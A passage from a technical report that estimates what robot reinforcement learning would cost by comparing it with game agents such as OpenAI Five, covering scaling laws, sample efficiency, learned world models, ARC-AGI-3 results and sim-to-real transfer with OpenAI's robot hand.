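Other assumptions about the amount of practice and the number of attendants give other totals.

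| Practice to match | Time with 1,000 robots | Cost at $10 an hour | Cost at $38 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Five, 45,000 years | 54 years | $3.9 billion | $15 billion |
| AlphaStar's league, about 13,000 years | 16 years | $1.1 billion | $4.3 billion |
| Rerun, about 9,000 years | 11 years | $0.8 billion | $3.0 billion |

OpenAI spent between $3.5 million and $37 million running the games for the practice in the first row, so the robots would cost at least a hundred times as much, and possibly several thousand times. All the rows assume that a robot learns as slowly as the game agents did, but it may learn much faster or much more slowly.

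The sum is large, but a government or one of the biggest technology companies could conceivably pay it. The time is harder to deal with. A computer can run a simple game much faster than real time, and OpenAI could make up for slow games of Dota 2 by adding thousands of processors. Physical events such as a cup falling can't be sped up, so the only way to collect robot experience faster is to use more robots.

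To collect 394 million hours of robot experience in 180 days, as OpenAI did in a game, a company would need about 110,000 robots, which would cost $4.4 billion at $40,000 each. The $10 hourly rate spreads that price over three years of use. If the company had no use for the robots after 180 days, the total bill would rise from $3.9 billion to about $7.5 billion. The company would also need 22,000 attendants on duty at any moment and a building to hold all the robots.

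More robots may not shorten training proportionally, either, since larger batches of games did not do so for OpenAI. Small robot fleets have done better. In *SOP* (2026), training sped up almost in proportion to the number of robots, and going from one robot to four raised the success rate after three hours of training from 80.5% to 92.5%. The researchers attribute part of the gain to variety, since the four stations differ slightly and a policy cannot overfit to the quirks of one. But four robots are far fewer than 110,000, and identical stations would at some point add little new experience.

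Robot fleets in experiments published in 2026 were still small. *Learning While Deploying* (2026) used 16 two-armed robots and reached an average success rate of 95% on eight tasks, including restocking groceries. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) pooled the practice of 96 robots. The robots in both projects began with policies that could already attempt the tasks and improved them through trial and error, whereas OpenAI Five started from nothing. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a survey of large networks that turn images and instructions into robot movements, advises developers to use reinforcement learning on deployed robots only if they can run many unattended trials safely. Even recorded movement data is scarce compared with game experience. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) used more than 100,000 hours of it, about one four-thousandth of OpenAI Five's practice.

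### When the environment costs more than the network

If experience is expensive and computing is cheap, it makes sense to spend more computing on each hour of experience. Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, worked out how much more. They trained networks of many sizes on three simple video games, on a one-against-one version of Dota 2 and on a toy task of labelling handwritten digits. Game scores often rise in fits and starts, so they measured skill by the least computing that a network of any size needed to reach the same score. Measured this way, skill followed a regular pattern:

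shortfall in skill = (N_c / N)^α_N + (E_c / E)^α_E

N is the number of parameters in the network and E is the number of interactions. The other symbols are constants fitted to each environment. The first term is the shortfall from a network that is too small, and the second is the shortfall from too little practice. Increasing N or E reduces only the corresponding term.

The computing needed for training is proportional to N × E, because a network with twice as many parameters takes twice as much arithmetic per interaction. To include the environment, Hilton and colleagues express its cost as a network size. They define N_e as the number of parameters in a network that would cost as much per interaction as the environment does. The total cost is then proportional to

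(N + N_e) × E

Suppose a network has 1 million parameters, and running the environment costs as much as running a network with 99 million. Each interaction then costs 100 million units. Doubling the size of the network raises that to 101 million, an increase of 1%, whereas doubling the amount of practice doubles the total cost. A larger network is therefore worthwhile in this case even if it helps only slightly.

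The best split is the one at which an extra dollar does equal good on either side. Making the network 1% larger reduces the first term by about α_N percent, but raises the total cost by only N / (N + N_e) percent. Adding 1% more practice reduces the second term by about α_E percent and raises the cost by a full 1%. Setting the two gains per dollar equal gives Hilton and colleagues' condition:

(1 + N_e / N) × α_N × (N_c / N)^α_N = α_E × (E_c / E)^α_E

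When the environment is free, the factor in the first bracket is 1. When the environment costs far more than the network, the factor is large, and the two sides are equal only if the shortfall from network size is very small. An expensive environment therefore calls for a bigger network for any given amount of practice. Hilton and colleagues conclude that it is usually inefficient to use a network much cheaper to run than its environment. They limit the rule to training from scratch and make an exception for very small budgets.

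### Dota 2 and a robot in the same units

OpenAI Five fits the rule well. OpenAI spent about 60% of its money on the two groups of GPUs that ran and adjusted the network and 30% on the games, so the learner cost about twice as much as the game. The network had 159 million parameters, which puts N_e at about 80 million for each hero's interaction. OpenAI's first network had 43 million parameters, about half of N_e. Under the rule, enlarging it was the right choice, though Berner and colleagues do not give this as their reason.

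An estimate of OpenAI Five's cost based only on its published compute would leave out about 70% of the spending. The same mistake is far more serious for a robot, as a second worked example shows.

This calculation assumes a robot that costs $20 an hour, between the two American estimates, and makes ten decisions a second. It also assumes a chip that does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful floating-point operations (FLOP) a second and rents for $2 an hour, which gives about 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar.

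$20 ÷ 36,000 decisions an hour ≈ $0.00056 per decision

$0.00056 × 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar ≈ 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP

One training step takes about six FLOP per parameter, two to run the network and four to work out how to adjust it. OpenAI Five's figures give about eight, which is close enough here. Dividing 4 × 10¹⁴ by six gives N_e ≈ 7 × 10¹³, or about 70 trillion parameters. The robot is nearly a million times as expensive as Dota 2 by this measure.

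Part of the difference comes from the falling price of computing. Dividing AlphaStar's training compute by The Register's estimate of its cost gives 3.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per dollar at 2019 list prices, a twentieth of the figure assumed here. At that price, the same robot would have had an N_e of about 3 trillion. Cheaper chips make robot experience more expensive relative to everything else in the budget, even if the robot costs no more than before.

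N_e also depends on how often the robot acts. If the robot made one decision a second, as the waste-sorting robots do, N_e would be ten times as high, although an hour of practice would cost the same and teach the robot roughly as much. Dollars per hour are therefore safer for comparing environments, while N_e is useful for judging whether a project has divided its money sensibly between computing and experience.

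The survey of robot models includes a network with 7 billion parameters. Training it on one robot interaction costs about one ten-thousandth as much as carrying out the interaction, so an estimate that counted only the network's computing would leave out nearly all of the cost.

This does not mean that robots should have networks of 70 trillion parameters. A project with 34 million interactions has far too little experience to train such a network from scratch, so the exception for small budgets applies. Larger networks also reduce the practice needed only up to a point. In one of the video games, Hilton and colleagues estimate that even an infinitely wide network would have needed about half as many interactions as the largest one they trained. A robot also needs its network to produce decisions quickly. According to *Vision-Language-Action Models*, a 7-billion-parameter model that produces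 its output piece by piece makes only a few decisions a second on a high-end consumer graphics card.

OpenAI Five learned from most of its experience about once and then discarded it, because Berner and colleagues found that using the same data two or three times could halve the speed of learning. Games cost only a few cents an hour, so collecting new data was better value. Kalashnikov and colleagues at Google chose a method for QT-Opt that could keep learning from old attempts. They stored all 580,000 grasps and adjusted the network on them up to 15 million times. This took a good deal of computing, but computing during training does not slow the robot down.

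## Measuring how many interactions a learner needs

The estimate of $4 billion to $15 billion assumes that robots would need as much practice as OpenAI Five did. People learn new games much faster, and one program from 2021 learned simple games with one five-hundredth of the play that an earlier program had needed. The actual cost could be far lower if much of this improvement carries over to physical work.

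A fair comparison between two learners counts the interactions each needs to reach the same level of skill. The choice of level matters because the last few points in a game can take more practice than all the rest. Both learners should receive the same observations, since a learner given a list of objects does not have to find them in an image. Whoever makes the comparison also has to report what each learner knew at the start. An adult picking up a game controller for the first time has already spent decades watching objects move, while OpenAI Five began with random numbers in its network.

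### People and programs at the same game

Hilton and colleagues compared people to an infinitely wide network, extrapolating its progress from that of the networks they had trained. This comparison favors the program.

Their first game was StarPilot, a simple shooter in which the player scores a point for each enemy destroyed. With the game slowed to three frames a second, a person scores around 20 after a few attempts. The network needs 18 million interactions to do as well, about 10,000 times as many, which implies that the person needs about 1,800, or ten minutes of play. Hilton and colleagues call the comparison unfair, because much of the difficulty in StarPilot is learning to recognise basic visual features, which people can already do.

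For the one-against-one version of Dota 2, Hilton and colleagues crudely estimate that a person would need 50 to 500 hours to match the network after 5 billion interactions. They put the difference in sample efficiency at 100 to 1,000 times. It may be larger, because at OpenAI Five's 7.5 timesteps a second, 5 billion interactions amount to 185,000 hours of play, or 370 to 3,700 times the human figure. They think this comparison may be fairer than the one for StarPilot, since the Dota 2 network receives structured data and the game is harder, though people still bring many useful intuitions to it.

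The ratio is larger for the full game at championship level. Someone who played ten hours a day for ten years would play 36,500 hours. OpenAI Five played 394 million hours, nearly 11,000 times as many, and Rerun played about 2,200 times as many. Both agents finished stronger than the best human team, which inflates these ratios, but they learned only 17 heroes, which has the opposite effect.

### Why OpenAI Five used up so much play

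OpenAI Five learned with an on-policy method, which adjusts a network using games that its current version has just played. Older games are misleading because the outcome of an action depends on what the agent does afterwards. For example, an early version may attack an enemy hero and lose because it fights badly. Training a later version on that game would discourage it from attacking, even though it would now win the same fight.

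Berner and colleagues measured this effect as staleness, the number of published versions between the network that generated a sample and the network being trained on it. The delay of a few minutes that slowed OpenAI Five's training amounts to a staleness of about eight. OpenAI aimed to keep staleness between zero and one.

Reusing samples also harmed learning. Using each sample two or three times could double the number of adjustments the agent needed to reach a given skill, and using it eight times could prevent the agent from ever becoming competent. This was probably because the network overfitted, adapting to the particular games it kept seeing instead of to the game in general. If the batches stayed the same size, using every sample twice would halve the new play per adjustment. With twice as many adjustments, the agent would need as much play as before and twice the computing.

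These tests covered roughly the first week of training, at an eighth of Rerun's scale, so the damage could differ later in training. Berner and colleagues suggested investigating methods that handle old data better.

### Horizon length

Practice also becomes less informative when an action's consequences take a long time to appear, a delay called the task's horizon length. A training program includes later rewards but discounts them, so a reward that arrives k timesteps after an action counts for γᵏ of its full value, where γ is slightly below 1. If γ is 0.99, a reward 100 timesteps later counts for 37% of its value.

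Berner and colleagues took a skilled Dota 2 agent trained with a horizon of three minutes, or about 1,350 timesteps, and continued its training with longer horizons. The agent won more often as the horizon increased, up to the longest they tried (6 to 12 minutes), although the gains diminished.

But looking further ahead also makes learning noisier. If the program credits an action with everything that happens over the next three minutes, most of what it counts has nothing to do with that action. Only more samples can average out this noise. Hilton and colleagues calculated how fast it grows in a simplified case where each timestep is independent of the one before. They define the horizon length h by setting γ = 1 − 2/(h + 1), so that h = 1 means only the immediate reward counts.

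The variance of a reward, which measures its noise, shrinks with the square of its discount. Adding up the noise from all later rewards therefore gives a total proportional to

γ² + γ⁴ + γ⁶ + … = γ² / (1 − γ²) = (h + 1/h − 2) / 4

This is zero when h = 1 and grows almost in proportion to h when h is large. Some noise remains even when the program credits exactly the right action. Hilton and colleagues' result adds the two parts:

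variance of an adjustment ≈ S + P × (h + 1/h − 2)

S is the noise inherent in the task, P reflects the noise from crediting the wrong actions, and neither depends on the horizon length h. If the variance is c times as large, the program needs c times as many samples to average it out. The number of interactions needed to reach a given skill is therefore a fixed amount plus an amount proportional to h.

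Suppose S is 100 and P is 1. Raising the horizon from 1 to 101 timesteps doubles the practice needed, and raising it to 1,001 multiplies the practice by 11. Over the first hundred timesteps, practice grows much more slowly than the horizon because the fixed part makes up most of the total. Beyond a thousand timesteps, doubling the horizon nearly doubles the practice.

Hilton and colleagues tested the prediction on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. At each timestep the agent saw a random digit, named it, and immediately received a reward of 1 if right and 0 if wrong. Its answer had no effect on later digits, but the researchers made the training program also credit each reward to earlier answers, using horizons from 1 to 256. As the horizon grew, the number of interactions needed to reach 99% accuracy closely followed a straight line, though less closely for short horizons and large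 networks. At very short horizons the number fell as the horizon grew, which they suspect was due to poorly chosen training settings.

In most real tasks, what a learner does at one timestep affects later ones. A robot that drops an egg changes what it faces next, and it cannot learn to use a drawer's contents until it has discovered how to open the drawer. The MNIST test does not require this kind of exploration, so a robot may need more practice than the straight line predicts. Hilton and colleagues also found that, to use computing efficiently, a network of the same size had to train about 2,000 times longer on Dota 2 than on MNIST with a horizon of 1. They consider horizon length a plausible cause of such differences, but Dota 2 differs from labelling digits in many other ways.

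A robot that makes ten decisions a second makes 1,800 in a three-minute attempt to make a bed. If the only reward comes at the end, its early decisions have a horizon of about 1,800 timesteps. Engineers can shorten the horizon by rewarding intermediate steps, such as getting hold of the cover, or by making each decision control a longer movement. At one decision a second, the same attempt takes 180 decisions.

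### Reusing old experience

Off-policy methods can learn from actions that an earlier version of the agent took. If a robot squeezed a wet glass with a certain force and the glass slipped, that result remains true after the policy changes. The training program keeps the recorded result and uses the current network to estimate how well the agent could do from there. It can therefore reuse each record many times, as Google did with QT-Opt's 580,000 stored grasps.

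DQN, a program that DeepMind trained on Atari video games, reused past experience but still needed 200 million frames for each game. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) converts this to 38.5 days of continuous play. Later programs reached higher scores partly by using more data, up to 100 billion frames, or 52.7 years of play. The review points out that no human record-holder could have practised that long, because Atari games had not existed for 52.7 years.

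Researchers therefore introduced a test called Atari 100k, which allows 100,000 interactions in each of 26 games. *Pretraining Representations for Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2021) explains that this is roughly the two hours that human testers had to learn the games. The test measures skill as a human-normalised score:

(agent's score − random player's score) / (human's score − random player's score)

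Random play scores 0% and the human testers score 100%. The testers had two hours of practice, so a score of 100% is far below expert level.

### Practising inside a learned model

A program can reduce the number of real interactions it needs much further by learning a model that predicts how its environment will respond to each possible action. The program uses real interactions to improve the model and gets most of its practice from the model's predictions, which require only computation.

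*Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes EfficientZero, a program that uses this approach. After two hours of play per game, it had a mean score of 194% and a median of 109%. DQN had a mean of 220% and a median of 96% after 500 times as much play. The median is more reliable because very high scores in a few games can raise the mean.

EfficientZero builds on an earlier program, MuZero, and works as follows:

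1. One network compresses the screen image into a list of numbers, called a state.
2. A second network predicts the next state and the reward for any action the program might take.
3. Before each move, the program searches through sequences of imagined actions, spending more time on those that look promising.
4. The search usually finds a better move than the policy would have picked by itself, so the program trains the policy to choose as the search does.

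MuZero did poorly with little data, partly because rewards gave it too little information about how the game works. Ye and colleagues also trained its model to predict the state computed from the next real image. Each interaction then provided hundreds of numbers to learn from, even when there was no reward.

EfficientZero's model also no longer has to predict the exact moment of a reward, only the total reward over several steps. In the tennis-like game Pong, it is hard to predict the frame in which a player will miss the ball, but easy to predict that a paddle that stays still will eventually miss it. The third change deals with stale data by taking the first few rewards from the old record and using the current model to estimate the rest.

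The comparison with people is unusually fair because both the program and the people learned from the screen and practised for about two hours. They reached similar scores, even though the people had the advantage of already knowing what a ball or a wall was. Learning by trial and error therefore does not have to be thousands of times slower than human learning, at least in simple games.

Nobody has shown that the 500-fold saving would carry over to OpenAI Five's 394 million hours. Errors in a learned model compound with each predicted step, and the horizons in Dota 2 are thousands of timesteps long. If the saving did carry over, a robot fleet would need about 790,000 hours of practice, which would cost $8 million to $30 million and take 1,000 robots about 39 days.

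### Learning directly on robots

Dreamer, another program that learns a model, has been used for some of the fastest learning on real robots. It trains its policy on 16-step sequences generated by its model, and a separate network estimates the rewards that would come after those steps. The model predicts compact states instead of full images, so a single graphics chip can process about 16,000 sequences at once.

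In *DayDreamer*, Wu, Escontrela and colleagues (2022) ran Dreamer on four robots without a simulator or demonstrations. Each robot started from scratch with the same training settings.

| Robot | Task | Practice | Decisions (calculated) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1, four-legged | Roll over, stand up and walk | 1 hour | 72,000 | Walked at the target speed |
| UR5 arm | Move three balls between bins | 8 hours | 58,000 | 2.5 objects a minute |
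| XArm | Move a soft object between bins | 10 hours | 18,000 | 3.1 objects a minute |
| Sphero Ollie, wheeled | Drive to a fixed spot | 2 hours | 14,000 | Reached the spot and stayed near it |

The four-legged robot rolled off its back within five minutes and could stand about 20 minutes later. When the researchers began pushing it over, it learned in ten minutes to withstand light pushes and get up quickly after hard ones. An off-policy method without a model learned to roll over in the same hour, but not to stand or walk.

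On the two arms, Dreamer approached the speed of people controlling the same arms. The methods without a model learned only to pick up an object and drop it back into the same bin, which earned a point for the grasp and lost it for the drop. Wu and colleagues suggest that these methods needed more experience than they could collect. On the wheeled robot, however, a method without a model did about as well as Dreamer.

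At U.S. robot-hour prices, the UR5's eight hours would cost $80 to $300. That is far less than Google spent on its fleets, but the UR5 learned to move the same three balls between the same two bins, while QT-Opt learned to pick up unfamiliar objects. The XArm had trained after sunset, and its performance collapsed when morning sunlight reached the scene. It took about five hours to recover. A household robot would need to cope with daylight without retraining. The researchers also wrote the robots' reward rules by hand and warn that many hours of practice wear out the hardware.

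Later projects have also used learned models. For *WorldPlanner* (2025), a person steered an arm through about four hours of random play without having to reset the scene. The researchers spent three days training a model on these recordings with one graphics card, and the robot then used it to plan how to push an object across a table. For *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL* (2026), researchers trained policies entirely inside learned models before running them on a real arm, a humanoid and a four-legged robot. The tasks were still short, such as pushing a cube or lifting an object.

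*WorldSample* (2026) uses a model to generate extra experience while a robot practises. This reduced the average number of training steps by 59%, from 56,000 to 23,000, but it reduced physical practice time by only 23%, from 83 to 64 minutes.

### Pretrained models in unfamiliar games

EfficientZero and Dreamer learned from scratch. Hilton and colleagues expected the gap between people and programs to be smaller for networks that had already learned useful representations, and recent results on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games, support this.

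The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the test. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. The score for each level depends on how many actions the player takes compared with a typical person who completed the level on a first attempt:

level score = (person's actions / program's actions)²

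A program that takes 100 actions where a person took 10 scores 1%. Time spent thinking does not count.

When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, the best leading model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the best verified score in July as 7.78%, by GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September (ARC Prize, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). In November, GPT-6.2 Astra reached 70.3% (Zvi Mowshowitz, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, November 2026) and Claude Fable 5.2 reached 79% (Mowshowitz, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, November 2026).

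All of these scores come from the standard setup, in which a model carries forward only the notes it saves. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with a setup that also preserved its earlier reasoning, and that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%. Better memory therefore accounts for part of the improvement. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar effect for GPT-5.6 from preserving its reasoning and condensing long histories.

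With its reasoning preserved, GPT-6 Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. It took 51.7% fewer actions per level on average, so people no longer have an advantage in sample efficiency on these games.

GPT-6 Astra recorded the positions of objects and the effects of each action in a compact notation, which it used to plan. In one maze game, where it could also run code, it wrote programs to find routes and predict the guards' movements, and checked its predictions against what happened. Like EfficientZero, it built a model of the game and used it to plan, but it wrote the model as rules and code. It could do this after a few observations because of what it had learned before. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) reports a public score of 75.56 for a similar approach, using an open model on a single graphics chip. That system kept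 its discoveries in text files and did not train its network on the test games.

This way of learning takes a lot of computation per action. GPT-6 Astra's standard run cost about $26,000 for 55 games, or $475 a game, while ARC Prize paid human testers about $13 per game attempted, plus bonuses. Paying for more computation to reduce the number of actions makes little sense in a game where actions cost almost nothing, but it could be worthwhile on a robot.

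The prior knowledge behind these scores is harder to report. The games avoid language, cultural symbols and similarities to existing games, but a company could still train a model on large numbers of similar puzzles. *ARC-AGI-3* reports evidence that Gemini 3 had seen data from earlier tests in the series. The model used those tests' colour code correctly although the prompt did not mention it.

Julian Togelius and colleagues proposed a more demanding test, in which a program would learn a new video game in about the time a skilled person takes, perhaps tens of hours. NYU's *Why AI Still Can't Beat a New Video Game* called this far beyond current capabilities and said that language models did surprisingly poorly at unfamiliar games. The ARC-AGI-3 results make that judgement out of date for short puzzles, but they do not establish whether it still holds for long real-time games.

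### From puzzles to movement

ARC-AGI-3 is designed not to test motor skill. The game doesn't advance until the model acts, and each turn requires only a keypress or a click. The same action in the same situation always has the same result. ARC Prize cautions that the test does not represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world.

Some of this ability should still be useful to a robot. A model that can infer the rules of a strange puzzle could probably work out the controls of an unfamiliar dishwasher, or find the cutlery in a new kitchen without repeatedly searching the same drawers. The robot would then need less physical trial and error to decide what to do.

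Carrying out the decision is a different problem. The right grip on a wet glass depends on friction and on small movements that a camera may not show, and the robot has to correct its grip many times a second. A written rule such as "hold wet glasses more firmly" does not specify how much force to use. The glass can also fall before a model finishes reasoning, and the robot cannot undo the drop. The ARC-AGI-3 scores are therefore good evidence that pretraining reduces the practice needed to understand a new situation, but almost no evidence of how much practice a new movement takes.

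### Evolution and childhood

When people begin a new task, evolution has already shaped their bodies and brains, and they have practised seeing and moving since birth. On the view that this counts as training, people seem efficient only because the comparison leaves most of it out.

If all of a person's waking life counts as training, a 20-year-old who has been awake for 16 hours a day has had about 117,000 hours of it. Hilton and colleagues' one-against-one Dota 2 network needed 185,000 hours at OpenAI Five's rate of play, so the gap shrinks from hundreds or thousands of times to 1.6 times. OpenAI Five's 394 million hours, however, are still about 3,400 times the 20-year-old's waking life.

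Counting a person's whole life as training for one game is unfair to the person, because the same childhood also prepares them to cook, drive and learn any other game. The network's 185,000 hours taught it only Dota 2. The fairer comparison is with a pretrained model, whose early training also supports many later tasks.

Evolution's contribution is much harder to measure in hours. A foal can walk on the day it is born, so inherited structure can replace a great deal of practice. A four-legged robot using Dreamer learned to walk in an hour without inherited structure, although engineers had designed its body and written its reward. Evolution may matter more for skilled use of the hands than for walking, but these examples are not enough to tell how much more.

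If robots mostly lack the practice a child gets, supplying it would not be especially expensive. A five-year-old who has been awake for 12 hours a day has had 21,900 hours of experience. One robot station running 20 hours a day would supply as much in three years, at a cost of between $220,000 and $830,000 if each hour costs $10 to $38. A company would have to pay only once, because it could copy the trained network to every robot of the same design. But companies lack a learning method that can get as much out of those hours as a child does.

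## Replacing real experience with simulation

An hour of practice costs less than two cents for a simulated robot hand and $10 or more for a real robot. In 2019 OpenAI gave a simulated hand about 13,000 years of practice with a Rubik's cube, as much as AlphaStar's whole league had at StarCraft. The real hand then completed the full test sequence in two of ten attempts. Simulation can therefore supply as much practice as the game agents had, but how much carries over to a real robot depends largely on how much of the task involves touching things.

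### How a simulator moves a robot

A physics simulator calculates motion in small steps of time, often a few thousandths of a second each. OpenAI used one called MuJoCo for its robot hand. The developers' guide, MuJoCo's *Computation*, gives the equation that the program solves at each step:

M v̇ + c = τ + Jᵀf

M describes the masses of the moving parts and how they are distributed, and v̇ is their acceleration. The term c covers gravity and the forces that come from rotation, τ covers motors and springs, and f is the force at each contact. Jᵀ converts contact forces into their effects on the joints. A step goes as follows:

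1. Work out where every part is from the angles of the joints.
2. Find which parts touch or overlap.
3. Calculate the contact forces f.
4. Solve the equation for the accelerations.
5. Use the accelerations to update the speeds, and the speeds to update the positions.

Most of this takes little computation. A rigid body can't bend, so six numbers describe its position and orientation no matter how complicated its shape is. One core of a desktop processor can simulate a humanoid with ten contacts about 100 times faster than real time.

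Step 3 is the hard part. One approach treats each contact as a stiff spring that pushes overlapping objects apart. Stiff springs require small time steps, as *Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-World Impacts* (2021) explains. Suppose a 300-gram mug, which weighs about 3 N, presses a hundredth of a millimetre into a table. The spring has a stiffness of 3 N / 0.00001 m = 300,000 N/m, and the mug would vibrate on it at √(300,000 / 0.3) = 1,000 radians a second. A simple simulator becomes unstable if its time step exceeds 2 divided by this frequency, or 2 milliseconds. If the table is 100 times stiffer, the limit falls to 0.2 milliseconds, and simulating a second of motion takes ten times as many steps.

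The other approach treats objects as perfectly hard and computes the forces that stop them from overlapping. Each contact may be separating, sticking or sliding, and what happens at one affects the others. Ten contacts have 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible combinations of these states. Solvers avoid trying them all, but no known method is fast in every case.

MuJoCo lets objects overlap slightly, which makes the forces much easier to calculate. As a side effect, an object cannot start to slide without also lifting a little. Its developers reply that real materials deform too, so perfectly hard contact is also an approximation. Even so, *Contact Models in Robotics* (2023) compared the common methods and found that some of them can severely widen the gap between simulation and reality.

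Cloth is harder to simulate because it has no fixed shape. A simulator represents it as a mesh of thousands of points, each of which can move separately and touch any other part of the cloth. *Real Garment Benchmark (RGBench)* (2025) tested meshes of 5,000 to 40,000 points and found that MuJoCo slowed dramatically as the number grew. At 20,000 points, it was about 65 times slower than the paper's own simulator. The points of contact within a liquid also change as it moves, and the liquid can split and merge as it pours.

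### Turning a block in the hand

In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (2018), Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained a policy to turn a block in the palm of a five-fingered robot hand until it reached a target orientation. After each success the hand was given a new target, and an attempt ended when it had reached 50 targets, dropped the block or gone 80 seconds without reaching a target. They used the same training system as for OpenAI Five. Simulations on 6,144 processor cores produced about two years of simulated practice every hour, and eight GPUs updated the network.

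Their simulator was only roughly accurate. It applied force directly to the joints, whereas tendons move the joints of the real hand, and it treated the soft fingertips as rigid. A policy trained in a single simulator like this can learn to rely on its errors and then fail on the real robot. This loss of performance is called the sim-to-real gap.

The researchers dealt with this problem by domain randomisation, which means training in many different simulators instead of one. Before each attempt, the program changed the block's size by up to 5% and multiplied friction by a random number between 0.7 and 1.3 and the masses by one between 0.5 and 1.5. It also delayed some actions, sometimes hid a fingertip's position and pushed the block at random. "They messed their simulator up in all kinds of crazy ways," Leslie Kaelbling, a roboticist at MIT, told MIT Technology Review for *A robot hand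 taught itself to solve a Rubik's Cube*.

Randomising friction during training can make a policy grip more firmly. To hold a 400-gram mug between two fingers, a robot must press each finger with a force of at least the mug's weight divided by twice the friction coefficient. If the coefficient is 0.5, that is 3.9 newtons. A policy trained only at 0.5 might learn to press with 4 newtons and would drop a slightly more slippery mug. If friction is randomised between 0.35 and 0.65, the policy has to press with 5.6 newtons to hold the mug across the whole range. A strong mug can withstand that force, but it might crush a paper cup.

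A policy with memory can do better by identifying which case it is in. After OpenAI's policy had handled the block for five seconds, researchers could tell from its internal state whether the block was larger or smaller than average 80% of the time. On the real hand, the policy with memory made a median of 13 turns in a row, while two policies without memory made medians of 3 and 3.5.

Andrychowicz and colleagues also trained policies with some of the randomisation removed and gave each ten attempts on the real hand.

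| Training | Median successes in a row, real hand |
|---|---|
| Full randomisation | 13 |
| No noise in the observations | 8.5 |
| Fixed friction, masses and other physics | 2 |
| No delays, random pushes or similar effects | 2 |
| No randomisation | 0 |

Much of the fully randomised policy's skill did not transfer. Its median in simulation was 50 successes, the highest possible score, while its ten real attempts ranged from one success to 50. With an eight-sided prism, the median for real attempts fell to five, and the hand never turned a ball more than a few times in a row. The researchers did not let the policy use the hand's touch sensors because their readings would have been too hard to simulate.

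Randomisation also increased the practice the policy needed to learn to turn the block, from three simulated years to 100. At the one to five cents per core-hour assumed for Dota 2, simulating 100 years cost $3,000 to $15,000. The same practice on real robots would cost $8.8 million at $10 an hour. A real hand would not need randomisation, though. If it could learn in three years, its practice would cost about $260,000, or 17 to 85 times as much as the simulation. This is a fairer measure of what simulation saved, but it leaves out repairs. Even in testing, the real hand broke often enough that Andrychowicz and colleagues called this one of their main problems.

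### The Rubik's cube

A Rubik's Cube has moving parts, which makes it much harder to simulate than a block. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019) describes a model of 26 rigid pieces. The pieces jammed too easily when their edges were sharp, so the researchers rounded the edges. They adjusted the cube's physics only roughly and relied on randomisation for the rest.

Choosing the ranges by hand had taken months for the block, so OpenAI automated it:

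1. Start with a single simulator whose settings match measurements of the real hand.
2. Fix one setting, such as friction, at the edge of its current range and draw the others at random from theirs.
3. Run the policy several times and average the number of targets it reaches.
4. Widen the range if the average is above an upper threshold, and narrow it if the average is below a lower one.
5. Repeat with other settings while training the policy on simulators drawn from the current ranges.

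The task therefore gets harder as the policy improves, much as opponents get stronger in self-play. On the block task, the researchers compared automatic randomisation with manually chosen ranges, training with each for about 14 days. The manually chosen ranges gave a slightly higher average in simulation, 42.5 successes in a row against 40.5, but on the real robot hand they averaged 2.7, against 13.3 for automatic randomisation. A policy's score in simulation was a poor guide to its performance on the robot.

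Small changes in the equipment also affected performance. When the researchers reran their 2018 block policy on the updated hand, its average fell from 18.8 successes to 4.0.

Estimating the cube's orientation from camera images showed a similar gap between simulation and reality. A vision network trained without randomised lighting, colours and camera positions was off by 4 degrees in simulation and 129 degrees on real images. With randomisation, the error was 6.5 degrees in simulation and 7.8 degrees on real images.

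The main test was a fixed sequence of 26 face rotations and 17 turns of the whole cube, which is about as long as a solution can be. A conventional program chose the moves, so the network only had to carry them out. With sensors inside the cube measuring how far each face had turned, the best policy got at least halfway in six of ten attempts and finished in two. With cameras alone, it got halfway twice and never finished. Ten attempts are too few for a precise estimate, because two successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 3% to 56%.

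OpenAI's *Solving Rubik's Cube* reports that a simulated robot hand had solved the cube by July 2017, two months after the project started. Getting it to work on a real hand took another two years and three months. Irpan (2019), a robotics researcher, wrote that the work was interesting only because it ran on a real robot.

### The same laboratory, the same year

Training the cube policy took several months on 64 GPUs and 920 machines with 32 processor cores each (29,440 cores in total). OpenAI Five had about 3.5 times as much practice but used about 78 times as much training compute. Epoch AI estimates 6.7 × 10²² FLOP for OpenAI Five and 8.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP for the cube policy.

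The size of the networks explains most of this. Judging by their layer sizes, the cube policy and the network that estimated its future rewards had about 28 million parameters together, while OpenAI Five had 159 million. The hand also made 12.5 decisions a second, while OpenAI Five made 37.5 across its five heroes.

The cube figure covers only the networks. Three months on 29,440 cores would add about 64 million core-hours, or $0.6 million to $3.2 million. OpenAI had 460 cores for every GPU that adjusted the cube network, compared with around 110 for OpenAI Five, so simulating the hand took a lot of computation relative to its network.

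A shortage of practice therefore probably does not explain the two-in-ten result. More computing might still have helped, since performance on the real hand kept improving as the randomisation widened. The best policy averaged 26.8 steps of the sequence, compared with 17.8 for a policy trained on slightly narrower ranges. OpenAI did not continue far enough to find out where the improvement would stop.

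### Why OpenAI closed its robotics team

OpenAI decided in October 2020 to stop its robotics research, a spokesperson told VentureBeat for *OpenAI disbands its robotics research team*. The news came out in July 2021, when Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder who had led the team, mentioned it on a podcast, Gradient Dissent's *What could make AI conscious?*

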